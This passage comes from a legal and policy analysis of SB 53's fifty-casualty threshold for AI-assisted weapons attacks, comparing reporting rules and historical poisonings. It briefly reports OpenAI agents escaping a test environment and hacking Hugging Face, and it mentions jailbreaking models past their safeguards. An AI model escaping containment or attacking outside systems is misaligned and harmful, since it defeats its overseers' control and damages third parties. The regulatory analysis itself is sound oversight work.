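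Fifty is too high only if future attackers will be about as capable as past ones and a catastrophe threshold should be low enough to include the attacks they can carry out. The 2025 trial gives some support to the first condition, as do Aum's organisational failures, which a chatbot would not obviously have fixed. The developers' findings count against it, as does the gap between the models in the trial and those available by the end of 2026.

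The conclusion also leaves out the seriously injured, and counting them puts the Tokyo attack past the threshold. The assumption about what a threshold should include is a choice about the law's purpose, so casualty records cannot prove or disprove it.

The opposite conclusion requires more assumptions, namely that lack of skill kept past tolls low, that AI supplies the missing skill, and that no other obstacle would then keep tolls low. Lack of skill is a good explanation for the low toll of Aum's biological programme, but a poor one for Oregon or the Litvinenko killing, and probably for the anthrax letters too. The evidence that AI supplies the missing skill is fairly strong for knowledge but weak for practical work.

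Whether other obstacles would still keep tolls low depends partly on how they combine. If an attack must overcome several independent obstacles, its chance of success is the chance of overcoming each one, multiplied together. With four obstacles and a one in ten chance at each, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Removing one obstacle completely raises this to one in 1,000. Doubling the chance at all four raises it to one in 625, so modest help with every obstacle can increase the chance of success more than removing one entirely.

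Bleek's account suggests that Aum faced many hurdles, so help with knowledge alone would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues' trial offers a rough check on whether small gains on individual tasks multiply. Their model estimated a 1.3-fold gain for completing all three core tasks, no more than for a single typical task, but the uncertainty intervals are too wide to rule out that gains multiply.

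Even if lack of skill was the main obstacle and AI removes it, that doesn't show that 50 is the right threshold. An AI-enabled epidemic with 100,000 deaths would exceed a threshold of 50, 100 or 1,000. The exact figure would matter if AI instead made attacks like the one in The Dalles, which led to 45 known hospital admissions, slightly larger. That would take much less help from AI than starting an epidemic, but the published forecasts don't cover it.

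## How the law treats an AI-assisted attack that falls short

Suppose a frontier model had given expert-level help to the attackers in Matsumoto, Tokyo, Oregon and the anthrax mailings. SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk in two duties it places on developers, and an attack below the threshold could matter for both. The first duty is to assess and manage risks, and an attack that killed few people can be good evidence that a later one could kill many. The second is to report certain events to the state, but it is unclear whether an attack with 50 or fewer casualties must be reported.

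### Duties that depend on a risk

Most of the duties that apply before any attack fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law requires each of them to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

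These duties apply even if nobody has been hurt, because the definition concerns a "foreseeable and material risk". The Tokyo attack killed 14 people, but anyone who studied it afterwards could foresee that another sarin attack on a crowded subway might kill more than 50.

The risk also comes from everyone who uses a model, not from a single attacker. Suppose that each attack carried out with a model's help had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the casualty test. The chance that at least one of ten such attacks would pass is

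1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

SB 53 does not specify how likely an outcome must be for the risk to count as "material".

The act also does not expressly require a developer to reassess a model after someone misuses it. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it must publish a new summary only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. However, the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that still called the risk remote after its model had helped with an attack like the one in Tokyo would struggle to use that defence. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, so a promise in a framework to reassess a model after serious misuse would be binding.

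The act's protection for whistleblowers also depends on risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that employees should not have to wait for "dramatic occurrences" before they can raise concerns. This criticism is only partly right. The whistleblower chapter has its own list of serious incidents and protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of them. But those employees may disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk before it causes any harm. One of them could therefore warn the Attorney General about a small attack that the developer had no duty to report.

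### Two readings of the reporting clause

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, but only large developers face a penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation. If someone uses a model's help to carry out an attack, the category of incident most likely to apply is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can be read narrowly or broadly.

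On the narrow reading, the harm itself must pass the casualty test or the dollar test. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm that large, and a risk normally materialises when the feared outcome happens. If forecasters warn of a risk of more than 50 millimetres of rain, a light shower doesn't mean the risk has materialised.

On the wide reading, the risk materialises when the foreseen danger becomes real, for example when someone uses a weapon that a model helped to make. Any resulting harm is then reportable, even if it is far below the threshold. The words "harm resulting from" add more to the clause's meaning on this reading. If a risk materialised only once more than 50 people had been killed or seriously injured, the clause could have referred just to the materialisation of the risk.

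The act's purpose also favours the wide reading. According to its findings, reports should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Officials would usually already know about an attack with more than 50 casualties, though not necessarily about the model's part in it. The California Assembly committee that analysed the bill wrote that the reporting system would track "severe or high-risk events", which suggests that an event could be reportable because it was dangerous, even if the harm was limited. But the same passage describes the threshold as 50 deaths, so its wording is not a reliable guide to fine distinctions.

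Commentators have described the clause in different ways without discussing the ambiguity. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), an alert for lawyers, refers to "any harm" from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, which fits the wide reading, but the word "any" isn't in the statute. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that the law "sets a high bar" for reporting, which fits the narrow reading better. That article also lists chemical or biological weapons as a separate way to meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but the statute also requires harm above the threshold, so an attack with such a weapon wouldn't qualify on that basis alone.

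The closest thing to an official interpretation is a comment about a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At a hearing in August, a deputy director at Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53's list of dangers includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control. On the wide reading, the hack would have been reportable if it caused some harm and if damage above $1 billion was foreseeable. The official's comment fits the narrow reading more easily, but he may have thought that damage on that scale was not foreseeable.

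The narrow reading fits the word "materialization" more naturally, but the wide reading would better serve the act's purpose. Because the act instructs courts to interpret it liberally, a court could choose the wide reading in a close case. But it might hesitate to penalise a developer for failing to report under such an unclear rule.

### The four attacks under each reading

The table assumes that a model gave expert-level help and that its developer knew about it.

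| Attack | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, 1994 | reportable if hospital admission counts as serious injury (65 or 66 people); otherwise probably not | reportable |
| Tokyo, 1995 | reportable on severe cases (54 to 67 people) or hospital admissions (at least 121) | reportable |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | not reportable on casualties (at most 23 people) or cleaning costs (about $320 million) | reportable |
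| Oregon, 1984 | not reportable on the recorded figure (at least 45 people) | probably reportable if hospital admission counts as serious injury; otherwise doubtful |

The anthrax letters show most clearly why the choice of reading matters. They killed five people, and about 32,000 started preventive antibiotics, so more than 50 deaths or serious injuries were plainly foreseeable. Yet on the narrow reading, a developer whose model had helped the sender would not have had to report this harm to Cal OES.

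It is harder to say whether the Oregon attack meets the threshold on the wide reading. An attack that led to 45 known hospital admissions could easily have led to 51, and the group had planned a larger poisoning for election day. But a risk of more than 50 serious injuries is harder to establish if "serious injury" means lasting or severe physical impairment, because most people recover from salmonella.

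The Oregon case also shows how an early report could help health officials. They did not know for about a year that the outbreak was deliberate, but a developer that found the plan in a user's conversations could have recognised the attack within days. On the narrow reading, the developer would have had no duty to tell Cal OES.

Under the wide reading, exact casualty counts matter less, and so does whether two mailings are one incident. The developer instead has to judge what harm was foreseeable, which leaves more room for disagreement. Some fatal attacks would still not be reportable. The poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko was aimed at one man, and it would not qualify if the foreseeable danger was to him and a few bystanders.

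Both readings require some harm, so if police arrest a group before it releases anything, there is no harm to report, however many people the group meant to kill. The plot could still be strong evidence of a catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to take that evidence into account in its next assessment.

### Stolen models and loss of control

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for some other incidents. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) if the theft results in any death or bodily injury, and must also report a loss of control that causes either.

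If the Rajneeshees had stolen a model's weights and used them to plan the Oregon poisonings, the theft would have been reportable as soon as one customer fell ill, assuming illness counts as bodily injury. If they had received the same advice through an ordinary paid account, then under the narrow reading the same attack would have been reportable only if it had killed or seriously injured at least 51 people.

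Earlier versions of the bill treated theft and loss of control even more strictly. Late amendments required that the theft or loss of control cause death or bodily injury, according to the online commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. In the whistleblower chapter's separate list, property damage from stolen weights is also enough.

One plausible reason to treat these incidents differently is that a developer is responsible for guarding its weights and controlling its model, while a customer is responsible for their own crimes. But this is a better reason to assign blame differently than to have different reporting rules, because officials need to know about a dangerous attack whoever was at fault.

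Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards probably does not count as a loss of control by its developer. If it did, a single injury would make the attack reportable. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists weapons assistance separately from "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a model that follows an attacker's instructions is still under its user's control, although not in the way its developer intended.

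### Help that may not count

The comparison so far has assumed that the model's help met the legal standard. Under the definition of catastrophic risk, the help must be expert-level, the developer's activity must materially contribute to the harm, and the information must not be publicly available in a similar form. If any of these conditions is not met, the weapons provision does not make the attack reportable, even if hundreds of people die.

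The requirement of expert-level help could exclude the Oregon attack, because the commune already had a medical laboratory and its leaders may have needed little more than ordinary technical knowledge. SB 53 does not specify whether expert-level help means help that an expert could give or help that only an expert could give. A routine answer from a laboratory technician might meet the first standard but not the second. The help must also be with creating or releasing a weapon, so advice on winning a county election or dealing with the police would not qualify.

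The main difficulty with the anthrax letters would be showing that a model materially contributed. If Bruce Ivins sent them, the attacker was already an expert, and a model might only have saved him some time. Whether that is enough depends on how much difference a contribution must make to be "material". Hardly any help to an expert would qualify if the attack must have been impossible without the model, but a great deal would if saving a few weeks is enough.

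The public-information exclusion applies only if the other source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also fits general facts better than advice on a particular problem. If an attacker describes a failed attempt and a model works out what went wrong, there may be no similar advice in any public source. Aum, whose biological programme failed repeatedly, could have asked many such questions.

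Judging any of these conditions requires reading the conversations, which the developer normally holds. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, but they will rarely have this evidence. A developer that reports an incident must explain why it qualifies, which could look like an admission that its model contributed to the harm. That gives it a reason not to report doubtful cases, although it can be fined for failing to report an incident that qualifies.

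### How quickly a developer must report

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same list of critical safety incidents as California's law, so it has the same ambiguity, but its reporting deadline is shorter. Developers will have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. New York's period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever is earlier. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the California act does not define "discover".

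The anthrax letters show how much the difference could matter. The first person to die, Robert Stevens, died on 5 October 2001, four days before the postmark on the letters to the two senators. If a developer had connected his death with a user's conversations that day, New York's deadline would have been 8 October, the day before the postmark, and California's would have been 20 October.

Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. That could have brought the deadline forward to 6 October. But all of these deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents. On the narrow reading, the first mailing did far too little harm to count as one, so no report would have been due before the second mailing.

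New York may settle the ambiguity sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine says the state's Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the RAISE Act, while Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. New York's fines for repeat violations are also higher, at up to $3 million. California may shorten its deadline, since in November 2026 a state panel recommended 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

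Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors do not have to wait for an attack, so they could find a serious risk even when there is no incident to report.

California and New York let developers follow an approved federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if it is at least roughly as strict. As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

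### Real cases from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, charged a woman with attempted murder and contaminating food or drink. They alleged that she had used ChatGPT to research poisons before drugging her husband, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Her husband, who says he became violently ill, sued OpenAI that November, as Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

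Even if every allegation is true, the case would not have been reportable under SB 53. There was one alleged victim, so the harm does not meet the fifty-person threshold on the narrow reading. It almost certainly does not meet it on the wide reading either, because a plan to poison one person's drinks does not foreseeably endanger more than 50 people. The alleged poisoning also took place in 2025, before the act came into force on 1 January 2026. The lawsuit names GPT-4o, which may not have been a frontier model under the act. That depends on how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model, which the company has not published.

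The husband's lawsuit is the tenth accusation in less than two years that ChatGPT abetted a murder or attempted murder, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*. A duty to report every injury a user inflicted with a chatbot's help would therefore lead to regular reports of ordinary crimes. SB 53's weapons provision would exclude most of these crimes even without a casualty threshold.

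Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with AI's help. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a study of terrorists' use of chatbots, notes that details of the case remain secret. Police have not publicly linked the case to a chemical or biological agent. If they stopped the plot before anyone was hurt, it would meet neither reading of the harm clause.

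The roughly 35 research efforts that Anthropic identified as a possible biological concern in September 2026 would not meet it either. The company reported no resulting harm, but the cases could still affect how it assesses what its models might enable.

### What California has published

Cal OES has not published any figures on the reports it has received. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The portal was not yet available when Mondaq's guide appeared, so the guide directed developers to the contact details on the agency's website.

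The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor containing only anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

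If the first annual report lists no weapons incidents, that could mean that no model has helped with a harmful attack. It could also mean that developers did not discover such an attack, or that they did and decided it was too small to report.

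## Choosing a threshold for AI-assisted weapons misuse

A legislature could revise the fifty-person threshold by changing the number, the meaning of serious injury or the kind of event that counts. Applying each option to the historical attacks shows which of them it would cover, which it would miss and what else it would cover. The comparison assumes that a model gave the attackers expert-level help, so only the nature and size of each attack determine whether it counts.

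The threshold affects which risks developers must assess and which attacks they must report. Lowering it would probably change the assessments less than the reports, because a model that could help someone seriously injure ten people with a nerve agent could probably also help them injure 51. The developer would have to assess that risk under either threshold.

### Keeping the figure at more than fifty

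The present rule covers the Tokyo attack under most definitions of serious injury, and the Matsumoto attack if hospital admission counts as serious injury. It does not cover the Oregon poisonings, the anthrax letters or attacks on one person, such as the killing of Alexander Litvinenko.

The best argument for keeping the fifty-person threshold is that a fixed number is predictable and leaves out ordinary crime. California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure, so a developer can write one risk assessment for all three. The threshold also excludes cases such as a spiked drink that only one person drank, so nobody has to decide whether the drink was a chemical weapon.

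Two published criticisms of SB 53 do not challenge the fifty-person threshold. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law lacks verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and a way to keep up with the technology. It wants any federal law to let an agency change which incidents developers must report. The initial threshold would then matter less, but developers' reporting duties would be somewhat less predictable.

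In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) call the bar for reporting high and warn that sharing less information might make it harder for governments to address future harms. They are comparing the law with its earlier drafts and New York's original bill, and they don't propose another figure.

### Lowering the figure to ten

Neither of these critics has proposed a threshold of ten, but there is a case for it. The main argument is that it would cover the anthrax letters. Eleven people had the inhalational form of the disease, including all five who died, so the attack would meet the threshold even if none of the skin cases was serious. The Tokyo attack would meet it on deaths alone. The Matsumoto attack killed eight people, so it would meet the threshold if at least two survivors were seriously injured, and hospitals admitted 58 people.

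Whether the Oregon attack meets the threshold would still depend on the definition of serious injury. It would meet the threshold if the 45 hospital admissions count, but not if only the two documented cases of serious physical impairment do.

A lower threshold would probably not give officials too many reports to handle. If they follow the power law that fits terrorism in general, attacks that kill at least ten people would be about 11 times as common as attacks that kill at least 50, but they are still rare. By Binder's count, at most 54 attacks killed ten or more people between 1990 and 2024, fewer than two a year worldwide. Criminal poisonings and attacks with many injuries but few deaths would add to this total, but only cases in which a model had helped would be reportable.

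A better objection is that a lower number makes the definition of a "single incident" matter more. The two anthrax mailings fall short of 50 whether they are counted together or separately. At a threshold of ten, they would qualify together but might not separately. The September mailing would qualify only if at least ten of its 11 cases were serious, and the October mailing, with eight cases, only if it also caused at least two of the three cases that investigators could not assign. A legislature that lowered the number would also have to decide whether related attacks count together.

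The lower figure would also cover some crimes with private motives. The nuclear scientist in Guangzhou had a grudge against one business rival, but 14 people had at least moderate symptoms. Catastrophe is a strong word for that, though officials might still want to know if a model had helped him.

### Changing what counts as an injury

A legislature could keep the figure of 50 and define serious injury as any hospital admission. The Matsumoto attack would then meet the threshold, along with the Tokyo attack, and nobody would have to work out which patients stayed only for observation. The Oregon and anthrax attacks would still fall below it.

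This rule's weakness is that admission depends on the hospital as well as the patient. If 51 frightened people stayed overnight after a harmless release, the event would qualify as a catastrophe. A far worse attack could stay below the threshold if hospitals ran out of beds. Excluding stays for observation, as California's workplace safety law does, would keep the frightened patients out of the count, but the count would still miss injured people who couldn't be admitted for lack of beds.

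If the threshold counted everyone who was poisoned, Oregon, with 751 cases, and Guangzhou, with 75, would meet it. The Litvinenko killing might too, since 137 people in Britain had raised polonium readings, although most received very small doses. The anthrax letters, with 22 or 23 cases, would still fall short. Such a rule measures the wrong thing, because it includes an outbreak in which nobody died but excludes a biological attack that killed five people. It would also count large tear gas attacks, even if nearly everyone recovered within hours.

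### Weapons offences with no minimum toll

Federal criminal law, by contrast, sets no casualty minimum for its main offences involving these weapons. Govinfo's *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, 18 U.S.C. 2332a, makes it a crime to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The definition covers weapons that spread toxic chemicals, involve biological agents or release dangerous radiation, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 18, §2332a*. The offence does not require any injury, but the sentence can be death if someone dies.

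The definition also includes ordinary bombs, so a weapon need not be capable of mass destruction to qualify. A jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under this section for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people.

Section 175 of the same code makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. Section 229 covers similar conduct with chemical weapons, as well as their use. Both sections cover attempts and conspiracies, so police can make an arrest before anyone gets hurt.

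A version of SB 53 built on this model would cover all the deliberate attacks in the earlier sections, however few people they hurt, as well as Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological releases of 1990 to 1993. But it would also cover much else, a difficulty the Supreme Court encountered in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that a close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months she tried to poison the woman at least 24 times. The woman's only injury was a minor thumb burn, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under section 229. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

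All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, even though the wording of section 229 seemed to fit. The section covers almost any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to harm people. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the justices, found no clear sign that Congress had meant the law to reach a local assault like this. He argued that the prosecutors' reading would turn a law about war, terrorism and assassination into a general federal law against poisoning. He concluded that the meaning of "chemical weapon" depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances of their use.

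Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the statute plainly covered what Bond did, but that Congress had no power to punish it. He also complained that the majority had made a broad law unintelligible. His complaint matters for drafting a reporting rule because a developer with 15 days to file needs to know what the rule covers.

Roberts relied partly on the principle that ordinary crime is mainly the states' responsibility. That reasoning would not apply to a California law, so a court would have less reason to read the law narrowly. The court would still have to decide whether a poisoned drink is a weapon, a question the allegations in the Charlotte case would raise.

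A legislature could try to exclude minor poisonings without using a number. It could limit the rule to a list of especially dangerous agents, such as the federal list of select agents, the germs and toxins that the government controls most strictly. But salmonella isn't on that list, so the rule wouldn't cover the Oregon attack. The legislature could instead use a phrase such as "mass casualties", as SB 1047 did. That would clearly exclude Bond's crime, but it's unclear whether it would cover the Oregon attack, which made hundreds of people ill and killed nobody.

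### One death under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a published case for covering smaller attacks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to report serious incidents. They have ten days after learning of a model's involvement if it directly or indirectly led to someone's death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to one person's health.

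The threshold comes from the AI Act itself, which defines a serious incident to include "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person’s health" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The code specifies that the harm can be mental or physical, while SB 53 does not specify whether psychological trauma counts.

All four main attacks and the Litvinenko killing would be reportable. Bond's attack probably would not be, because a minor burn is hardly serious harm. The code therefore excludes the most trivial poisonings by the severity of the injury, without having to define a weapon. Under the code, it also matters less where one incident ends and another begins, because a company can include similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period.

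However, the code also covers many events unrelated to these weapons. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help could be reportable, and so could a suicide. The drafters partly addressed the reporting burden by letting the level of detail vary with the severity of the incident. A state that wanted a narrower rule could require a report of a single death or serious injury only when someone had used a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Private poisonings would still count if a court regarded the poison as a weapon.

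A low threshold is also of limited use if the deadline is long. If a developer had linked its model to the anthrax letters on the day Robert Stevens died, the EU deadline would have been 15 October 2001, six days after the postmark on the letters to the two senators.

### Adding attempts and near misses

Any rule based on the number of victims excludes attacks that fail. Aum's biological releases seem to have harmed nobody, but they were a better warning of what the group wanted to do than many attacks that caused casualties. A reporting rule could include attempts that might have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, even if they hurt no one.

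As Singer and Phillips-Robins note, SB 53 already requires developers to report a model's deceptive behaviour if it materially increases catastrophic risk. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so it would be consistent to also require a report when a user tries to carry out a mass poisoning with a model's help.

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. But if it gives the company reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, the company must update the report in which it made that case. The code therefore treats near misses mainly as evidence about a model. SB 53 does not expressly require such updates.

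The strongest objection is that developers would report a lot of innocent activity. Binder's database has 593 events worldwide over 35 years, including plots, or about 17 a year. Anthropic alone flagged roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days, a rate of more than 400 a year. If suspicion were enough to require a report, most reports might concern ordinary scientists.

Requiring evidence that the user intended an attack would remove most of these reports, but it would also exclude some real plots, because people who plan attacks have good reason to hide their intentions. That is a serious weakness, though a rule that applies only after people are hurt or killed misses the same plots and others.

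Another objection is that police already know about the plots they stop, but they may not know what a model contributed, and the developer may be the only one with the conversations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, reports that the European Commission warns that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost, and wants companies to keep such records before anything serious happens. The Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which could make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. The guide says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

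### Reserving the threshold for the largest harms

OpenAI uses a far higher figure in its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred only to "many individuals". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework further, but no revised version seems to have appeared by late November.

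OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The argument is strong if an AI-assisted epidemic is a real possibility. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause more than 100 times as many deaths as all 390 chemical, biological and radiological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2018 combined. A safety team with limited time should arguably spend most of it on preventing such an epidemic.

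As a legal threshold, though, the figure would exclude every non-state attack in the record. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Tokyo attack falls far short even if all 1,038 moderate and severe cases count as grave injuries. The state attack on Halabja would meet the threshold, and the one on Ghouta might. The dirty bombs that Sandia National Laboratories modelled would cause at most about $30 billion in damage, which is 15 per cent of $200 billion.

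A government that waited for harm on that scale would also have no smaller cases to learn from. OpenAI uses the figure to help decide which dangers to track, not to trigger incident reports, and it notes that its safeguards address many harms below this level. Once it tracks a danger, other tests determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI associates its High level for biology and chemistry with more frequent terrorist attacks using known kinds of agent. Such attacks have never killed thousands of people, so even a company focused on the largest harms has reason to prepare for smaller ones.

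OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which gives the casualty figure as "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. The Tokyo attack, which killed 14 people, would not meet that threshold. The omission may be harmless, because OpenAI also undertakes to manage catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an employee who relied only on the shorter wording could dismiss an attack that met the law's threshold. When OpenAI (2026) released the document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework's higher figure remains important inside the company.

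### Testing the model instead of counting victims

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide which safeguards a model needs mainly by testing what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Such a test can be run before anyone has been hurt, and it doesn't depend on medical records, hospital capacity or the meaning of "single incident".

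OpenAI's High level applies if a model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company measures this help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the standard from drifting, because each new model might look only slightly more helpful if compared with the last. Anthropic's CB-1 level is similar. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's policy, quotes it as requiring that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but Anthropic attaches no number to that phrase.

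The EU code also describes the risk from these weapons without a casualty figure. It describes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve.

These tests fit Aum better than the other attackers. The group wanted to use known weapons on a large scale, and its biological programme lacked practical skill. The Oregon attackers used a common food-poisoning germ, so help with their plan might not meet CB-1. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was an expert using a known agent. OpenAI's High level covers beginners using known threats, while the part of its Critical level about experts covers dangerous new threats. The governance framework puts a model that merely "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier. Litvinenko's killers used a radioactive poison. CB-1 does not cover such poisons, and OpenAI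 treats them as a subject for research, without a High or Critical level.

The companies can also rewrite their own tests. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change so quickly. But ARI points out that under SB 53 a company can drop a commitment just by publishing an updated policy, whereas only a legislature can change the figure of 50.

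Vagueness is another problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, calls the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. A count of victims is also ambiguous in some ways, but outsiders can at least check it against hospital and police records.

Capability tests also can't determine when a developer should report an attack, because they measure what a model can do, not what somebody did with it. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Replacing the figure of 50 with a capability test would therefore change little in the law's assessment requirement, and would leave the reporting rule without a criterion for when developers must report.

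### The options against the cases

The table assumes that the developer knew its model had helped. The row on attempts covers any attack, successful or not, that could foreseeably have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The last row shows whether a model capable of giving the attackers the help they needed would probably reach OpenAI's High level or Anthropic's CB-1.

| Option | Tokyo | Matsumoto | Oregon | Anthrax letters | Litvinenko | Aum's biological releases | Bond |
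|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 killed or seriously injured | caught | only if admission counts | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Ten or more killed or seriously injured | caught | almost certainly caught | only if admission counts | caught | probably missed | missed | missed |
| More than 50 killed or admitted to hospital | caught | caught | missed on the recorded figure | missed | almost certainly missed | missed | missed |
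| More than 50 killed or poisoned | caught | caught | caught | missed | only if raised readings count | missed | missed |
| Any use or attempted use of such a weapon | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught | unclear |
| One death or serious harm to health (EU code) | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed | probably missed |
| Attempts and attacks that could have hurt more than 50 | caught | caught | probably caught if admission counts | caught | probably missed | caught | missed |
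| Thousands killed or gravely injured | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Capability test | probably reached | probably reached | doubtful | doubtful if the sender was an expert | not reached | probably reached | not reached |
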